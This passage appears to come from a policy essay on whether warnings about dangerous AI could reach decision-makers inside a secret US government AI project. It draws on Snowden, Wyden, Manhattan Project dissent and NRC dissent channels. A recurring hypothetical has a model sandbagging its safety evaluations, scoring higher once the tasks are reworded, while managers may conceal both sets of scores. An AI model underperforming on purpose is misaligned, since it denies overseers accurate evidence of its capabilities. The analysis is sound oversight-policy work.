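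Snowden flew on to Moscow on 23 June, apparently intending to continue to Latin America. The United States had cancelled his passport, and Russia gave him asylum on 1 August. He became a Russian citizen by presidential decree on 26 September 2022. He still lives in Moscow, and his wife and children are now applying for citizenship, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026). He has never been tried on the charges. He has said he would return if he could tell a jury why he acted, which the judge did not let Ellsberg do.

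The committee contrasts Snowden's flight with the tradition of civil disobedience, in which people stay and accept the penalty. Ellsberg disagreed, writing in 2013 that he had been free on bail and able to speak throughout his own case, while Snowden would have waited for trial in a cell. But exile has made Snowden easier to dismiss, because he depends on a government with good reason to want what he knows. An AI researcher who fled to a rival state would be in an even worse position. The researcher might know how to build the model, so officials would have good reason to treat the warning as a defection.

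### Whether Snowden tried the official channels

In March 2014 Snowden told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. In May he told NBC that he had raised them with the NSA's lawyers and compliance staff. Good Morning America reported that he summed up the response as "You should stop asking questions."

The NSA responded by releasing one email exchange. On 5 April 2013, Snowden had asked its lawyers about a training course that seemed to rank presidential orders equally with statutes. A lawyer replied that he agreed an order cannot override a statute and invited Snowden to call. The agency said it could find no other message from him raising concerns. According to PBS, its former director, Keith Alexander, said it had also found nobody whom Snowden had told in person.

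Both sides claimed support from the email. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said it did not register concerns about the NSA's activities, while Snowden's legal adviser Ben Wizner called the issue "a red herring" (both quoted in The Washington Times, 2014). The emptywheel blog post *Snowden’s Emailed Question Addresses One Abuse Revealed by His Leaks* read the agency's statement more narrowly, as ruling out only other emails to the general counsel's office. It also argued that Snowden's question was pointed, since some of the surveillance he exposed rested on presidential orders.

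In a two-year review, the House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that Snowden had told any CIA or NSA official that intelligence activities were illegal or immoral. It did find one more contact with NSA oversight staff. In June 2012 he visited a compliance office, upset at failing a test on the rules for foreign surveillance, and complained that the course was rigged. The training officer did not remember him questioning the surveillance itself.

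To avoid disturbing a future trial, the committee's staff did not interview Snowden, his supervisors or his co-workers for the review. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The review is inconsistent in places. It says that no co-worker recalled Snowden raising concerns about the legality or morality of US intelligence, but a few pages earlier it describes one who remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. It states that he never earned a high-school equivalency diploma, but a footnote mentions that an associate claims to have seen official records of one.

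Even so, Snowden has the weaker case. He may have made spoken complaints that left no record, but he has not publicly identified the ten officials he says he told. The only written question anyone has produced came four months after he first contacted a journalist, and it alleged no wrongdoing. Complaining to a colleague is also different from reporting to someone who can act.

The committee also says Snowden was not a whistleblower at all, because the law does not protect disclosures to the press. That is right if whistleblowing means only legally protected disclosures. Under the broader definition, which includes warnings to the public, he was a whistleblower about the phone records, though much of what he took had no obvious connection to wrongdoing.

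### What protected a contractor in 2013

Snowden also argued that official channels were useless to him because the law did not protect contractors. Four sets of rules are relevant to this claim, and they protected him less than the committee implies.

| Rule in spring 2013 | Did it cover an NSA contractor's staff? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ICWPA | Yes | It opened a route to Congress but did not forbid reprisals |
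| Pentagon regulation 5240.1-R | Yes, in the committee's reading | It told senior officials to prevent reprisals but gave staff no right to sue |
| Pentagon contractor statute | Yes, until July 2013 | It dealt mainly with law-breaking related to a contract |
| President Obama's 2012 directive | Not against dismissal | Agencies had until July 2013 to set up their review procedures |

The committee concedes that the contractor statute fit Snowden's case poorly, because he objected to surveillance and not to how anyone performed a contract. An amendment that took effect weeks after his disclosures excluded intelligence contractors from the statute.

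If Snowden meant that he had no lawful way to reach Congress, he was wrong, but he was largely right that he could not have counted on keeping his job. The committee says that it routinely receives disclosures from contractors and that he could have approached it anonymously, but outsiders cannot check what happened to those contractors.

Snowden never tested the third premise, because he made no complaint that anyone could punish. He pointed instead to Thomas Drake, the NSA official whose prosecution collapsed in 2011. Drake had taken his concerns to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional investigators before going to a reporter. The government charged him over classified material, not over those complaints, but Snowden could easily have concluded from the case that people who complain internally risk punishment.

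### Reporting a programme that a court had approved

Suppose Snowden had filed a complaint under the ICWPA in April 2013, saying the phone-records programme was illegal. The inspector general would have found a court order that judges had renewed for almost seven years. Snowden would have had to argue that the judges had misread the statute, without any opinion from them to rebut. A cautious inspector general could reasonably have decided that the complaint did not appear credible, or that it was a disagreement about policy.

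If the inspector general had accepted the complaint, it would have gone to the intelligence committees. The procedure would have worked as intended, but Congress would have learned nothing new, because the committees already had the court's first order and the government's application.

Clapper's testimony might have been a better subject for a complaint, because false statements to Congress count as an urgent concern. But the members who would have received that complaint already knew the answer was false. They could not say so in public without revealing the secret, and those who objected to the programme could only hint at it.

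Most other members of Congress knew much less. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the rules barred them from reading the court's order. Before Congress extended section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the government supplied a five-page briefing paper for members to read in a secure room. It contained no legal analysis. It mentioned technical compliance problems but omitted the court's 2009 finding that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the rules. Members could not take their notes away, and their personal staff could not get the clearances needed to help them. In 2011 the House committee did not offer the paper to the full House.

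Defenders of the programme can fairly reply that two presidents, a court and the responsible committees had approved it, and that a technician in Hawaii should not have overruled them. Judge Wilkinson raised the same concern about a single employee in Morison's case. But approval counts for less when the people giving it hear only one side. The court heard only government lawyers, and most legislators had no fair chance to evaluate the secret meaning of the law they voted on.

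Those lawyers also turned out to be wrong, in the board's view. Three of its five members concluded in January 2014 that section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Records of almost every call in the country could not all be "relevant" to an investigation in any normal sense.
- The orders made companies hand over new records every day, while the statute dealt with records they already had.
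- The statute let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

The other two members disagreed with the majority about the law, and federal judges reached opposite conclusions about the programme that winter. Most of the board would therefore have considered a complaint made in April 2013 correct, but competent lawyers could still have disputed it.

An official channel informs overseers of things they don't know. It is a good remedy when managers are hiding something, but a poor one when the overseers know about a danger and have accepted it. The sandbagging result could be either case. If the intelligence committees had seen only the low scores, a complaint about the reworded tasks would give them important new information. If the managers had briefed them on both sets of scores, and the president had decided to keep training because a rival was close behind, the person complaining would be repeating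 what the committees already knew and asking them to change their minds.

Snowden's case was easier than the researcher's would be in one respect, because the phone-records programme broke a statute, though it took years to establish that. No statute specifies how convincing a safety test must be before the government trains a more powerful model, so a fully authorised AI danger might break no law at all. The second premise is strongest here. Better deadlines and more independent inspectors general would not help much, because the obstacle is that the danger is authorised.

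### What changed after the disclosures

Secrecy had also kept the programme out of the ordinary courts. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a different surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. The first document *The Guardian* published was an order to Verizon. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued within days, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not authorise the collection.

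The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and bulk collection ended that November. Under the Act, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request specific ones with a court order. The Act also provided for outside lawyers to argue before the surveillance court in important cases, much as the board had recommended.

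A 2020 judgment undermined the government's main success story for its collection of phone records. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had been convicted with three others in February 2013 of sending $10,900 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. After the disclosures, the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau could not have reopened its investigation of Moalin without a tip from the phone records. On appeal, Judge Marsha Berzon (2020), in *United States v. Moalin*, held that the collection had violated the surveillance statute and might have violated the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. But the court upheld the convictions. The judges read the classified file and found that the phone records had not been necessary to obtain the wiretap that produced the main evidence. They wrote that the classified record did not support any contrary impression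 officials had given.

These results are stronger than anything that followed directly from the Pentagon Papers. Snowden's disclosure led to a change in the law, and official bodies later confirmed much of his complaint about the phone records. But he also exposed a programme that collected foreigners' emails and other messages from American companies, and the same board found in July 2014 that the core of that programme was lawful and valuable. Congress has renewed the law behind it more than once.

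### The alleged harm

The intelligence agencies believe Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents. The vast majority had nothing to do with electronic surveillance or privacy, according to the House Intelligence Committee's summary of its findings. Many concerned military and defence programmes. By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than 0.1% of them, or fewer than 1,500.

Ellsberg had read the study he copied, and he withheld the volumes on diplomacy. Snowden used automated tools to copy whole sections of the NSA's internal network, searched colleagues' personal drives and persuaded co-workers to share their credentials. One of those co-workers lost a security clearance and resigned. Snowden gave journalists a large archive and left them to choose what to print. The strongest justification for his disclosures is that they exposed the phone-records programme, but the court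 order to Verizon would have been enough to do that, so this justification covers very little of what he took.

The damage from the disclosures is hard to judge from public evidence. The committee alleges that the United States lost intelligence sources that had saved American lives, and that repairs will eventually cost billions of dollars, but its detailed examples are almost entirely blacked out in the public version. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents and identified 13 high-risk issues. However, it was looking for the greatest possible damage and assumed, as a precaution, that an enemy might have any of the files. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small subset and had no plans to examine most of the rest.

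The committee also says that Snowden has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow. He denies giving them documents and says he took none to Russia. Any former NSA contractor in Moscow would find such contact hard to avoid. The public evidence does not show what, if anything, Snowden handed over.

Blacked-out pages don't show whether a leak did great harm or none, because officials have an interest in exaggerating the damage but also real reasons not to tell enemies which losses hurt most. The public would have the same difficulty judging a leak from an AI project. One stolen file could matter more than Snowden's whole archive if it contained the model's weights, but outsiders might never learn whether a rival had used it.

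### Contractors and deadlines in a state AI project

Snowden worked for a contractor, as did about a third of the people with Top Secret clearances in 2012. The share could be much higher in a state AI project, because the government employs few people who can train frontier models and might leave most of those it needs on the payrolls of the companies that now employ them.

A contractor's researcher who blows the whistle risks angering both the company, which may fear for its contract, and the agency, which may have the authority to order the researcher off the project. But an AI company would be more independent than Booz Allen, which earned nearly all its revenue from the government. A company with many private customers and more technical knowledge than the officials supervising it could take its researcher's side.

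In 2018, Congress gave employees of NSA contractors a statutory claim against reprisal if they report a suspected violation of law. Someone in Snowden's position would therefore have less reason to say that contractors lack protection, but their complaint would still go to people who had approved the programme.

Time is a more serious difference. Almost 30 months passed between the first article and the end of bulk collection, even though the government confirmed the programme within days and nobody needed technical training to understand it. Reformers also benefited from a deadline, because Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015 and the programme's supporters needed a vote to keep it going. A state AI project would face no such deadline unless Congress wrote one into law, and it could train several generations of models in 30 months. Congress could limit further damage from phone-record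 collection by ordering the NSA to stop, but it could not recover an escaped model by passing a law.

### Closer monitoring of staff

Congress and the agencies responded to the disclosures by watching insiders more closely. They limited how many people had broad access to computer systems, required a second person to approve some sensitive actions, and moved from periodic checks on cleared staff towards continuous ones. Congress told the agencies to apply the same measures to contractors and their buildings. In March 2014 Clapper forbade intelligence staff to discuss intelligence matters with journalists without permission, even when the information was unclassified.

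There are strong reasons for such controls, especially in an AI project whose most valuable secrets might fit on a few storage devices. But the agencies were slow to adopt them. In August 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had still not fully carried out several of its own improvements.

The controls make another theft on Snowden's scale less likely, but they also affect people who intend to obey the law. A researcher preparing a complaint about sandbagging would open old test logs, compare results from different teams and perhaps save copies for the inspector general. A monitoring system might flag this as the start of a leak. The alert would probably go to the project's security office, and the managers named in the complaint could learn of it before the inspector general did.

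## Who can act on a warning when the government is the developer

Suppose the complaint about sandbagging gets past the security office and reaches everyone who may lawfully hear it. The argument's fifth premise is that these few people would be less able or less willing to stop the work than the audience of a public warning.

If a private company ignores a warning, the government can overrule the company. In June 2026 a single letter from the commerce secretary led Anthropic to disable two models. In a state project, the officials who could step in would also run the project and decide who may know about it. The United States has combined such roles before. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics thought it neglected safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

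| Possible listener | What the researcher or the government may lawfully disclose | What the listener could do to stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Project leaders | Anything within their own clearances and compartments | Pause a training run |
| The president | Everything | Order a halt, or replace the leaders |
| Intelligence committees | Complaints that follow the ICWPA procedure, and whatever agencies report | Question officials, cut funding, propose a law |
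| Other members of Congress | Mostly unclassified information, plus whatever officials agree to show them | Vote on funding and laws |
| Federal courts | Classified evidence relevant to a lawsuit | Order the government to stop breaking a law |
| Allied governments | Only what the US government decides to share | Protest, or withhold cooperation |
| The public | Unclassified information | Protest and vote |

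Only the project's leaders and the president could stop a training run within days, and they would probably be the people who had approved it. Everyone else would have to persuade them, cut off the project's funding or win a court order.

A president can receive a clear warning from the best-placed people in government and still go ahead. *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) gives an example from this year's war with Iran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had warned President Trump that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz. The administration underestimated the danger, Iran closed the strait, and the US military could not reopen it. Presidents hear many warnings, and people mostly remember the ones that came true. But the Joint Chiefs had more standing with the president than an AI researcher would, and no secrecy rule kept them from warning him.

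### What Congress would know

The president must generally keep the intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The Congressional Research Service's *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* points out that this duty applies only if something counts as an intelligence activity. The dispute over the 2019 complaint also turned on that question. A project in the Energy Department might therefore report to other committees, whose members have less experience of secret programmes.

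The law also lets a president tell even fewer people about some covert actions, which are operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. President Carter told neither intelligence committee in advance about the failed mission to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress agreed, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013), a president who finds that extraordinary circumstances require it may inform only the "Gang of Eight". These are the four party leaders in the House and Senate and the most senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.

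Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for restricting information to eight congressional leaders. Within 180 days, the president must either open the information to all members of both intelligence committees or explain to them why the restriction continues. The sponsors of the 1980 law meant the eight leaders to decide when to tell their colleagues, but the committees' published rules contain no procedure for doing so.

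Training an AI model is not a covert action, although using one to sabotage a rival's data centre might be. Officials therefore could not legally use this exception to hide a training run from the full committees, but presidents have limited notice of other activities too. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* describes a "Gang of Four", the leaders of the intelligence committees, which hears about some sensitive programmes for collecting intelligence and has no basis in statute. The Bush administration first disclosed its warrantless surveillance programme only to this group. The Federation also reported that Dennis Blair, a later director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the programme was not a covert action and that limited notice should not have applied. A military AI project could use a different exception, which lets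 the defence secretary restrict reports on the most sensitive special access programmes to the leaders of the defence committees.

Critics of these restricted briefings complain that members cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they hear with other committee members. These limits would be a particular problem with AI. A senator who learned that a model's scores had jumped after someone reworded the tasks would want to ask an expert whether that was alarming. If the only experts in the room worked for the project, the senator would hear only the managers' explanation.

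Even a well-informed committee cannot veto a covert action. Senator Howard Baker made sure the 1980 law included this limit. Supporters of restricted briefings reply that the eight leaders who receive them can object directly to the president, who would have to think carefully before ignoring them, and can press Congress to withhold money.

Control of funding is the strongest power Congress has here, because either chamber can refuse to pass a spending bill, whereas a law ordering the project to stop would have to survive a presidential veto. But this power works slowly. The CIA can start a covert action with money from a contingency reserve and needs Congress only to refill it, usually once a year. A frontier AI project would cost too much to run for long on such a reserve, but once Congress had paid for the chips and data centres, cutting the next year's budget might not stop a training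 run already under way.

Congress can also pay for a project without knowing what it is. In 1944 it authorised $800 million for the atomic bomb in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, a member of the House Appropriations Committee, wanted to know what the money was for. Patterson (1945), the under-secretary of war, recorded in a memo that he told Engel's group he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that eminent scientists and the country's most capable companies were behind it. He asked them not to discuss it in public. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, also asked questions, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded him to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan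 Project*. Truman did not learn what the project was making until he became president in April 1945.

How closely Congress scrutinizes the intelligence agencies also depends on which party controls it. *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a November 2026 Reuters report published in the Jerusalem Post, reports that Congress did little to scrutinize the agencies in the first two years of Trump's second term, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Democrats won both in the November elections and take over in January. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, plans to investigate retaliatory firings and whether analysts have censored themselves. He said an official survey showed intelligence staff felt "very real political pressure" in 2025.

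The same complaint could therefore get a much better hearing in 2027 than it would have had in 2025. The White House may resist. *Undaunted*, a column by a fierce critic of the administration, quotes a letter in which the White House counsel warned the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee that the committee's investigations "may cross the line into blatant criminality" (Rubin 2026).

### Members who know and cannot say

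On 26 May 2011 the Senate was about to extend the Patriot Act, including the section the NSA was using to collect Americans' phone records. Senator Ron Wyden, who had served on the intelligence committee for a decade, knew about the programme. In a speech published as *Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made Public* (2011), he said Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they discovered how their government had secretly interpreted the Act, and that many of his colleagues had not read that interpretation.

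Wyden could not tell them what it contained. He and Senator Mark Udall had proposed an amendment requiring the attorney general to publish the government's interpretation of the law without describing any particular programme. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) reported that the Senate did not allow a vote on the amendment and that the intelligence committee's chair offered a hearing instead. The extension passed 72 to 23. Two years later, after Snowden's disclosures, Wyden explained in *Sen. Ron Wyden on NSA Spying* that Senate rules had barred him from giving any specifics.

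Few people could be better placed to receive a warning than Wyden, who had lawful access, understood the problem, wanted to act and had a vote on the law in question. But his own warning to other senators contained no facts, so it gave them little reason to change their minds. His access was also limited. He was already on the committee when the Bush administration began its warrantless wiretapping, but officials kept the programme from him and nearly all of his colleagues.

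Wyden's speech also reviewed four earlier secret programmes. By his account, newspapers exposed three of them and a Senate committee disclosed the fourth, Project Shamrock, under which the NSA and its predecessor had read telegrams entering and leaving the country for about 30 years. The Ford administration had argued that disclosure would endanger national security, but the committee published the facts in November 1975 to win public support for a law to control the NSA. Congress passed one in 1978. So Congress can make a secret public when enough of its members agree, but Wyden was in the minority.

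A single member of Congress can take a greater risk. On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel called a meeting of his Subcommittee on Buildings and Grounds and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers. He later argued that the war was within the subcommittee's remit because war spending left less money for public buildings. He then put the whole study into the public record and reportedly arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to print it. A grand jury investigating the leak summoned one of his aides, Leonard Rodberg, and Gravel went to court to stop the questioning.

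In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either chamber. The justices had no doubt that the clause protected Gravel from prosecution over the subcommittee meeting. It also protected his aide Rodberg for helping him, because a modern legislator cannot work without aides. But it did not cover the deal with Beacon Press, which was not part of the Senate's work, and it did not allow anyone to break a criminal law while preparing for a hearing. The grand jury could also ask Rodberg where the documents had come from, as long as the questions did not touch on legislative acts.

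A senator who received the sandbagging scores could therefore read them out in a hearing without risking prison. The researcher who supplied them outside the lawful procedure could still go to prison, and investigators could question the senator's staff to identify the researcher. The clause also leaves the Senate free to punish its own members. A senator who read out secrets might lose a seat on the intelligence committee and the access to secrets that comes with it.

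### Courts and allies

Federal judges can read classified evidence without a clearance and can order the government to stop breaking the law. But someone with a right to sue has to bring the case, and people who do not know about a secret programme cannot easily show that it harms them. The government can also refuse to produce evidence, as it did after the 1948 bomber crash. Even a judge who saw both sets of scores could act only if the project had broken a law.

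Allied governments have experts of their own and reasons to worry about an American model that escapes control. But a researcher who contacted them directly would risk the heavier charges for passing secrets to a foreign power. Confiding in British officials was risky for American scientists even though Britain was a partner in the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser about the adviser's meeting with Leo Szilard two years earlier. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* explains that Groves hoped to find that Szilard had revealed something secret.

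An ally can stop a project only if an agreement gives it that power. Britain and the United States promised in the 1943 Quebec Agreement not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent on the day Groves wrote his letter.

### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the nearest precedent for a state AI project. Some of its scientists, who were well connected, tried to warn the government about what they were building. In the spring of 1945, Leo Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes refused to pass it to President Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

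On 11 June seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, finished the Franck Report, named after their chairman, James Franck. They argued against using the bomb on a city and proposed demonstrating it first, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Franck carried the report to Washington to give to Stimson. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives the bomb might save. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report.

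Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer formed a scientific panel that advised the Interim Committee, the senior officials responsible for policy on the bomb. After discussing the Franck Report, they wrote that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, in *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*). The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and it reaffirmed that recommendation on 21 June. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that neither group seriously considered the Franck Report's other proposal, international control of atomic energy.

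Szilard then organised a petition to Truman. Its opening words were "discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware", and he and 69 others signed the final version (Szilard, 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States*). At Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee, the army stopped people from circulating it because it implied that a usable bomb existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures. Most of the project's workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not have had an opinion about using it.

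Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, and then an assistant to Stimson filed it as secret. Few of the signatories stayed in weapons work after the war. Some no longer wanted to, but many could not get a clearance.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, resigned instead. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he asked to leave in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up on building one. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The file included invented conversations that he could easily disprove. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that they let him go but forbade him to tell anyone why, so he pretended he was leaving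 because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Joseph Rotblat did not publish his account of leaving the Manhattan Project until 1985. His biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks officials also pushed him out, because Britain wanted to remove foreign citizens from its team and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality (Wellerstein, 2012, *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*). Either way, the colleagues he left behind could learn nothing from his departure. A researcher who quit a secret AI project could also be barred from telling colleagues why.

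### Secrecy, hierarchy or war

Secrecy alone does not explain why the dissent changed nothing. The scientific panel had access to secrets, discussed the Franck Report and disagreed with it. Truman would probably have disagreed with the petition too if he had read it, since nearly all his close advisers wanted to use the bomb. They had a strong reason, because each week of delay in ending the war meant more deaths.

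Many scientists would not have joined a protest anyway. Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed after Germany stopped being a threat. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, while others hoped to end the war with Japan or feared for their careers. The scientists' collective view is harder to determine. Mitchell, in *The First Nuclear Protest*, says over 80% of those polled that summer favoured a demonstration. But the most popular answer was a "military demonstration in Japan", which some respondents may have understood as an attack.

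Szilard's petition never reached Truman because Groves, who disliked Szilard and wanted to use the bomb, controlled the only permitted route to the president. Secrecy left the scientists with nobody else to ask, since senators could not demand that Truman publish surrender terms before using the bomb and newspapers could not discuss a demonstration. Secrecy also limited what the approved advisers knew. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the scientific panel had known almost nothing about the military situation in Japan, including whether an invasion was necessary.

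Events after the war help to separate these causes. When Japan surrendered, Nichols wrote to people connected with the project that the limits on disclosure had not changed and that the Espionage Act still applied. But the public now knew that the bomb existed. Scientists campaigned openly against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress passed a law putting civilians in charge. The war ended in the same month that the bomb became public, so it is unclear from this success which change mattered more.

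In 1950, a few months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, Truman overruled Oppenheimer's official advisory committee and decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, although the United States was not at war. In both 1945 and 1950, leaders thought delay was more dangerous than going ahead. Managers of an AI project who believed a rival was close behind would think so too, and better channels for complaints would not by themselves change their minds.

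### The case that a state project would respond better

Supporters of a state project can also point to August 1945. On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, Truman forbade dropping another atomic bomb without his express permission. Groves had expected to have a third bomb ready about a week later. Stimson had already removed Kyoto from the target list over Groves's objections. Once someone in charge was convinced, a single order was enough, and no newspaper or court could have acted so quickly.

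A company's chief executive can also stop a training run, but has investors who expect a return and rivals who may not stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. If one company paused because its model might be sandbagging, its competitors could take its customers and perhaps train a similar model anyway. A single national project would have no domestic competitor and no shareholders, so it would lose less by pausing.

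People cleared to hear the warning could also see much better evidence than a journalist, who would have to guess what two sets of scores meant. The president could order a second team to examine the model, read its transcripts and repeat the test. Nobody would have to choose between revealing dangerous details and making a vague accusation, as Wyden had to. If the researcher was wrong, the second team could find that out without causing a public panic or helping a foreign rival.

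This is a strong case, and it shows that the fifth premise is wrong about ability. The people at the top of a state project would be more able to stop the work than any outside audience. They are much less certain to be willing. Officials have no investors, but they have budgets and careers to protect and promises to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that, without strong safeguards, a project's incentives would favour staff who make less cautious safety assessments, and that fear of a foreign rival could lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests are inconclusive.

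Relying on one person is also dangerous in itself. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, which an American president can launch without anyone else's agreement, and notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with this authority. Gibbons similarly criticizes the current system, in which a few chief executives decide when to release powerful models. But a chief executive who ignores a warning can still face regulators, lawsuits and a hostile Congress, while a president who ignored a secret warning might face only a few legislators who could not discuss it.

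For a state project to do better overall, its leaders would have to act on a much larger share of warnings than outsiders do now, because fewer people would speak up. Suppose half of the researchers with serious evidence at private companies warn outsiders, and one warning in ten leads to a pause. Then 5% of the dangers they notice lead to a pause. If secrecy cut the share who speak up to 10%, the project's leaders would have to act on half of the warnings to match that 5%. These figures are invented, but any similar drop in warnings would require a similar rise in the share that leaders act on.

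Leaders could plausibly respond that often under some conditions. Warnings would have to bypass the managers they criticise, unlike Szilard's petition, and reach the president or another official with power to halt the work. That official would need technical advisers whose jobs did not depend on the project. Someone outside the executive branch, probably in Congress, would have to know about the warning and be able to ask what had happened to it.

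The United States would also need a large enough lead to pause. A single project removes competition between American companies, but not with China. If China's models are 90 days behind, as some estimates suggest, a two-week pause to test for sandbagging would use up about a sixth of the lead. Many presidents might accept that. If the test confirmed the researcher's suspicion and the repair took six months, the president would have to decide whether to let China overtake the project, and very few people would be in a position to argue for waiting.

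## Proposals for keeping warnings possible inside a secret project

People could argue for waiting only if the warning reached them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several ways to get a warning past the managers of a government-run project, including panels that settle technical disputes, urgent cables to the president and a power for junior staff to briefly pause a training run. Other reformers would change who may lawfully hear classified evidence, or give people who publish it a defence in court.

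### Panels that have to reach a decision

Some agencies have a dissent channel, an official route for staff who disagree with a decision. State Department officials only have to read the objection and reply, while officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, have to investigate it and reach a conclusion. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends the NRC's approach for an AI project, where the most important disputes would probably be technical. This approach would weaken the argument's second premise, that lawful channels are poorly suited to warnings about AI danger, because the researcher with the sandbagging result could report that managers were misreading a test without having to accuse anyone of breaking a law.

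The NRC set up its Differing Professional Opinion process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes the steps:

1. An employee or contractor who cannot settle a disagreement informally submits it in writing.
2. The agency appoints a panel of at least three people, if possible experts from outside the chain of command. One should come from a list that the dissenter provides.
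3. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with everyone involved, then reads documents, interviews staff and writes a report.
4. A senior official makes the decision.
5. An employee can appeal to a more senior official, but a contractor cannot.

The NRC (2023) also has rules for protecting classified material in dissents, so a secret project could copy its dissent process. Dissenters keep their separate right to approach Congress or an inspector general, but they must carry out the final decision even if they still disagree.

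The process could fail at the fourth step, because the panel only gives advice. In an AI project, the official who receives the advice might be the one who approved the training run. The Energy Department's version partly addresses this by requiring a senior official's approval for any departure from a panel's recommendations. But the department also lets a contractor's senior manager make the first decision.

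### How existing channels have worked

The figures below come from POGO and from Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026).

| Channel | What the dissenter gets | Use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | A reply | Usually 5 to 10 messages a year | Generally within 60 days |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinion process | A panel review and a decision | Just over 3 cases a year, 2010–2018 | Mostly 200 to 300 days, 2005–2013 |
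| NRC Non-Concurrence Process, for decisions that are not yet final | A decision | Almost 15 cases a year, 2010–2018 | 59 business days, before 2026 |
| NASA dissenting-opinion process | A manager's decision, with appeals up to the head of NASA | Unknown, because NASA keeps no central record | 4 to 7 months in two cases |
| NASA Safety Reporting System | An investigation | Almost 25 reports a year | 9 to 18 months for non-critical cases |

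These channels sometimes change decisions. In 2019 the NRC rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel. After the employee appealed, the agency clarified its policies, and a senior official praised the employee's critical thinking.

But people who use the channels often say it hurt them. In a 2016 survey, every respondent who had submitted a Differing Professional Opinion reported some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings. In 2013, three-quarters of respondents who had used the Non-Concurrence Process said it had kept them from getting a better performance rating. The groups were small, and the surveys recorded what people believed, not proven retaliation. Still, colleagues hear these stories before deciding whether to file their own dissent. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that Renee Pedersen, who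 had managed both dissent programmes for years, produced the agency's internal study of the problem.

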